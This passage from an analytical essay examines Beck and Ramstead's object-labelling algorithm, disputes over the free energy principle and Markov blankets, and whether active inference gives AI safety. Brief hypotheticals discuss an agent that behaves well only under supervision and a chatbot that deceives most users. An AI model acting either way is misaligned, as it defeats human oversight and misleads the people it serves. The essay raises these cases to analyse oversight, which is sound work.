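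The algorithm works out the labels from its current estimate of the hidden variables, then re-estimates the variables from the labels. It repeats these steps, adjusting the numbers in the equations as it goes, to lower free energy, as in the wet lawn example. Beck and Ramstead say that writing these steps as a neural network gives a variation on the transformer, the design behind most language models. Their method is therefore closer to mainstream AI than the cave comparison might suggest.

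They tried it on four simulations, with at least ten runs each, and reported the run with the best score:

- **Newton's cradle**, the desk toy with five hanging balls. An older method with fixed blankets always picked out the middle ball. The new one usually labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Balls became the boundary only briefly, during collisions. Its second most common answer made the still balls the boundary between the two sides.
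- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labelled the flame as an object, followed it along the fuse, and dropped the label when the flame went out. Some runs chose the burned part instead, but these scored worse.
- **The Lorenz attractor**, a chaotic path that loops around two centres. The algorithm called the moving point "object" near one centre, "environment" near the other, and "boundary" in between.
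- **A simulated cell** that forms from a soup of particles. Allowed up to 11 objects, the algorithm found five: the early disorder, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus.

The fuse is the most impressive case, because critics had used flames as a counterexample. Surprisingly, the environment's variable tracked where the flame was, while the flame's interior variable tracked the heat it released. This is a little awkward for anyone who expects the inside of a thing to carry the best record of its situation, but Beck and Ramstead take it as a reason to pay more attention to the environment.

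The other cases show how loosely the method defines "object". The Lorenz system has only one moving point, so the two "objects" the algorithm found there were phases of that point's motion. In the cell, when a membrane changed shape, the algorithm gave it a new label. Relabeling like this would make it harder for a robot to keep track of a shirt while folding it.

Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they match human intuition. They also write that this version "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It assumes linear motion, so it treats anything more complicated as noise, and its labels soon become guesses once the data stop. This is a serious gap for robotics, where a robot has to recognise a glass in order to predict what it will do when the hand closes. The paper shows that a machine can find sensible objects in small, clean simulations, but a marketplace would need machines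 to do the same with camera footage of cluttered kitchens.

### Control and responsibility

The interview has chapters on language models as tools or autonomous agents, and on the feedback loop between people and AI. The chapter titles don't show what position either guest took, so the guests may not have made the points that follow from the argument.

Having an agent gather its own data by acting is the proposed remedy for poor grounding, but it makes control harder. If a language model that only answers questions is wrong about glass, a person can ignore the answer. An agent that learns by acting has to do things nobody requested, and it may break glass while learning that glass is fragile. Engineers can limit where it explores, but every limit also reduces the contact with the world that was supposed to improve it.

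Their approach has an advantage in dealing with the feedback loop. When people repeat a language model's mistake online and the next model trains on what they wrote, this causes the same double counting that was a risk in the 2022 network. A robot that gathers its own observations can break this loop.

Beck and Ramstead's definition of an object raises another problem. Under it, two things belong to the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside them. An honest agent and one that behaves well only under supervision are therefore the same type while both are supervised. Beck and Ramstead stress that types are specific to an environment, so the two agents could belong to different types in a new one. But an overseer would want to tell them apart before then, and would have to look inside them to do so.

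No chapter title mentions who is responsible for a model assembled from many owners' parts. At Mercedes-Benz, one company made both models, so it's clear whom to contact about a misplaced bracket. If a job needs five borrowed skills in a row, each works 96% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time, even though each owner has a good record.

One chapter, "Docker for Robotics", hints at a partial remedy. Docker is software that packages a program with everything it needs to run the same way on any computer. If a robot's skills came in such packages, it could log exactly which version of whose model it used. But a model that keeps learning after delivery is no longer the version its maker tested. And if the robot chooses on the spot which models to combine, nobody may have tested them together. The company that deployed the robot seems the fairest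 to hold responsible, because it decided to let the robot choose.

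## 2023 to 2026: what the free energy principle can and cannot prove

Ramstead's case for active inference relies on the free energy principle. In the July 2023 interview, he said that trying to refute the principle with an empirical counterexample would be like trying to refute calculus. He added that it is "a striking empirical fact" that the physical universe seems to conform to this kind of mathematics. Experiments could refute this second claim, but not the first. A theorem about things with Markov blankets holds whatever the world is like, but researchers still have to check whether a given cell, brain or robot has one.

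On 5 September 2023, Machine Learning Street Talk released a discussion between Ramstead, Friston and Chris Buckley, a professor of neural computation at Sussex. Ramstead complained that, from the literature, the free energy principle seems to have "17 different possible interpretations" and can mean one thing and its opposite. In his view, there is one principle with definite implications, and other readings are misinterpretations.

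Ramstead sounds more sceptical in the abstract for his lecture at Twente on 17 September 2026 (University of Twente, *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture*, 2026). He promises to cover what the principle is good for and where it "has yet to live up to the hype". He lists what people have taken it for, including an empirical law, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and remarks that these can hardly all be true. He ends by asking whether the principle is "too good to be true, or too true to be good". The second worry is more interesting, because a statement that is true of everything may tell us little about any particular thing.

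An announcement shows which questions Ramstead planned to raise, not how he answered them. It is also poor evidence that he changed his mind, because he and his co-authors had already accepted in the February 2023 version of *On Bayesian Mechanics* that the free energy principle is "vacuously true for all sorts of particles". They called it "something of a boon" that the principle implies nothing special about cognition.

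### Errors in the original proof

The most clear-cut criticism is mathematical. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that several steps in Friston's original derivation fail.

One problem is that Friston and others had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. Under the first, the inside and the outside never influence each other directly. Under the second, once you know the present state of the boundary, also knowing the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. Neither definition implies the other. Suppose the door between two rooms slams and startles a person in each. Ten seconds later the door has stopped moving but both hearts are racing, so one person's pulse helps to predict the other's. All the influence went through the door, but its present state doesn't show that it slammed. Biehl and colleagues give an example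 with four variables in which the inside and outside don't directly influence each other, but the correlation between them is still about 0.15 when the boundary is fixed.

The derivation was also supposed to show that the internal states of such a system always encode a belief about the outside, and that this belief matches the correct Bayesian answer. Biehl and colleagues found systems with no such belief, and others whose belief can be arbitrarily far from correct. Part of the mistake was to assume that an error with zero slope must be at its minimum, when the slope can also be zero on a plateau.

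In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead and his co-authors concede that this may undermine the original derivation, advise against citing it for this purpose, and point to a newer proof. In that proof, the belief depends on the *most likely* internal state given the boundary, not the actual one. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples don't apply to such versions, but they call the result "a different proposal". They also point out that the boundary alone determines this state, so it's unclear in what sense the inside holds the belief. This makes it hard to accept that there was only ever one principle.

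The best fix is a version that describes whole histories instead of snapshots and doesn't need the system to have settled. It handles the slammed door, because someone who knows the door's whole history knows about the slam. But Ramstead and his co-authors call this result "more minimalistic", because it leaves open which of many possible paths a system takes.

### Why large systems should have blankets

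In the July 2023 interview, Ramstead said that a large enough system is "bound to" have Markov blankets, "with a probability one". The argument assumes that the system has reached a steady state, in which the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. Take a variable *i* on the inside and a variable *j* on the outside, with no direct influence on each other. Whether they are independent given everything else depends on this sum:

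Σₖ Qᵢₖ Hₖⱼ

Here Q describes how the circulating part of *i*'s motion depends on each other variable *k*, and H describes how closely each *k* is statistically tied to *j*. If the sum is zero, *i* and *j* are independent given the rest. In a sparsely connected system, both lists are mostly zeros, and the sum is zero if no position is non-zero in both. Suppose each list has ten non-zero entries, placed at random. The chance of no overlap is about 33% with 100 variables and 99% with 10,000. Physical systems can be far larger than this, since a teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules.

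*Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) sets out this reasoning but agrees with critics that a lack of direct influence implies independence only in certain cases. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a later proof covers a broad class of systems, but only approximately and only for steady states with a particular mathematical shape. A footnote states that in "some of the more interesting cases" the boundary isn't strictly a Markov blanket. Ramstead left out these conditions when he spoke.

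The assumption of random placement also looks doubtful at a cell's boundary, where it matters. Molecules just inside and just outside the cell touch the same membrane, so their lists should overlap more than chance would suggest. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives two standard models of systems out of equilibrium, as living things always are, in which sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket.

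Buckley had co-written a critique with Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz, which found that blankets are hard to construct in simple linear systems. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which Millidge also co-wrote, dismisses those systems as small "edge-cases". In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) disputed parts of the critique but credited it with much of the field's improved understanding of the principle's scope.

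In October 2026, Pearson finally ran a direct test on a large system. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. Over about 96,000 observations of spots, it measured how much information the concentration inside a spot gives about the concentration in a ring just outside it. This was 0.075 nats, which a true blanket would cut to zero. Fixing the concentrations at the boundary cut it only to 0.061. Fixing the flow of chemicals across the boundary raised it to 0.130, because the flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so knowing the flow makes it easier to work out one side's concentration from the other's.

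The obvious boundary of the lifelike spot failed the test, but a thick band of its surroundings passed. When Pearson fixed the conditions in a band about as wide as the spot's radius, knowing the inside gave almost no information about what lay beyond. But bands around empty patches also passed, and they could be thinner. Pearson tested snapshots from one model without random noise, so a defender can still appeal to whole histories or to other boundaries, but in these tests having a blanket did not distinguish an object from empty space.

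### Does the principle fit too much?

Having a blanket means less when blankets are this easy to find. Beck and Ramstead note that the number of possible blankets grows combinatorially with the number of parts in a system. In *The Markov Blanket Trick* (2021), Raja, Valluri and colleagues deny that the principle is as general as its supporters claim, or that active inference can model everything organisms do. In Pearson's summary of their argument, a theorist who draws the blanket after the fact can redescribe any behaviour as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify.

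Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, replied that their argument is valid but has a flawed premise. The title alludes to a philosophers' saying about people who agree that one thing implies another but draw opposite conclusions. If the principle implies that even a stone looks as if it makes inferences, a critic can reject the principle because this is absurd, while a defender can accept the implication. *On Bayesian Mechanics* accepts it, because a sharp line between minds and the rest of physics would require something like a life force. This position is consistent, but it means that fitting the principle is no sign of intelligence.

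Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, which rose as each spot approached division and fell afterwards. Such a curve is not evidence that a system is making inferences, though it may resemble what one would expect from an agent managing its own life cycle. The spots' equations contain no beliefs, and a crude measure of how far each spot's profile departed from the average gave almost the same curve.

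A closely related charge is that scientists confuse model with world when they write a model in which a cell infers the state of its surroundings, then announce that the cell really does infer. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer that there are two models, which need not be confused. The scientist has one, and the cell has its own, because its internal states track what is outside it. In their metaphor, the free energy principle maps whatever in the territory "behaves as if it were a map".

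Tree rings show what is right about this. They varied with rainfall before any climatologist read them, so the tracking isn't just in the scientist's model. Few people would say the tree is estimating rainfall, but Ramstead and colleagues can describe it that way without confusion because they use a very thin notion of representation, on which anything one can model as an estimator counts. Confusion arises when someone moves from this thin sense to the everyday one. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), which restates the reply, admits that mistaking the model for reality "remains possible in principle". It also seems quite likely in practice, given the use of words like "belief" and "sentient".

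### The objection from living things

The September 2023 discussion, Metacast's *Autopoitic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle*, was a response to an enactivist paper by Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer. According to the show's description, the main disagreement was over operational closure, the idea that the processes in a living thing produce and sustain one another. For example, a cell's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes make the membrane.

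Ramstead answered that minimising free energy is mathematically equivalent to maximising entropy under constraints. Free energy equals the average of an "energy", −ln p(o,s), minus entropy, which measures how spread out the belief is. For the wet lawn, at the correct belief of 0.66, this gives 1.53 − 0.64 = 0.89 nats, the same figure as before. Minimising free energy therefore means keeping beliefs as spread out as the model allows. Enactivists say that organisms generate their own constraints, and Ramstead concluded that both sides are "talking about the same thing".

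The equivalence is good mathematics, but it relies on two meanings of "constraint". The mathematical constraint is a condition on probabilities, which the modeller supplies, while the cell's constraint is a membrane that it has to keep rebuilding. The construction in *On Bayesian Mechanics* assumes fixed constraints, which the modeller can update when necessary. It describes how a system behaves under its constraints, whereas the enactivists were asking how the system makes them.

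The philosopher Kathryn Nave develops this objection at book length in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (July 2026), Nave says that the principle makes explicit a common assumption that life is about maintaining stability. Nave thinks that organisms constantly fall apart and rebuild themselves, and that they can adapt because they tolerate a lot of variation that serves no present purpose. Nave also thinks that the principle's defenders have retreated to describing whatever happens after the fact, and questions the point of doing so, since a flexible enough formalism can describe anything.

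Nave grants that life also needs regulation and has "no issue" with much of the work that uses active inference, but objects to treating it as the foundation of cognition. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly uses blankets and active inference as "derived redescriptions" of an organisation that it explains in other terms.

Nave also argues that AI systems differ from organisms because they can't change their own objectives. This limitation is good for safety, because an agent that remade its own constraints, as a cell does, could develop preferences that its designers hadn't inspected. Ramstead's critics may therefore be asking for an ability that safety engineers would rather leave out.

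### From the principle to a safe machine

If every system that persists minimises free energy, then the harmful ones do too. A computer worm that copies itself whenever someone deletes it persists better than most harmless programs. Ramstead and his co-authors write in *On Bayesian Mechanics* that their framework supports no firm conclusions about what separates living from non-living things, or conscious from non-conscious ones. The same reasoning applies to what separates safe machines from unsafe ones.

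The theory's account of preferences has the same gap. When a system has a steady state, theorists can treat the conditions it is usually in as the ones it prefers. A chatbot that deceived people in 90% of its conversations, for example, would have a surprise of 0.11 nats when it deceived someone and 2.30 nats when it was honest, so by this definition it would prefer deception. For a chatbot that was honest in 90% of its conversations, the numbers would be swapped. The free energy principle is consistent with both chatbots and gives no reason to expect one over the other. If active inference agents have the "intrinsic safety" that VERSES claims for them, it must come from something other than the principle.

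Ramstead likens the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A defender can fairly reply that least action applies to collapsing bridges as well as standing ones, yet engineers still use such principles to work out what a particular structure will do. In the same way, the free energy principle could supply a method, while safety would come from a particular generative model and its preferences.

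This method doesn't depend on settling the disputes about Markov blankets either. Biehl and colleagues write that their objections don't affect agents that are *assumed* from the start to minimise free energy. An engineer who builds a robot chooses its cameras and motors, and so doesn't need a theorem to find its boundary. The defender can even argue that the principle's generality is useful, because if the same mathematics describes every agent, inspectors could fit a generative model to an opaque machine's behaviour and infer what it seems to prefer.

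That would be very useful, but behaviour alone often fits several models. A robot that never enters the kitchen may prefer to stay out, or it may believe that the door is locked. The difference matters once somebody opens the door. An advantage of having an engineer write the model is that it reduces this ambiguity, as long as the model stays readable as it learns.

Much work remains before anyone can assess an active inference agent the way engineers assess a bridge. Bridge builders know the loads and the strength of the steel, so they can calculate when a design will fail. For an active inference agent, someone would have to check its model against the world, show that its preferences rule out the harms in question, and test it in situations its designers didn't anticipate. An engineer could run the same checks on an agent that maximises reward using an equally readable model. If both passed,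 their safety would be due to the readable models and the testing, not the free energy principle.
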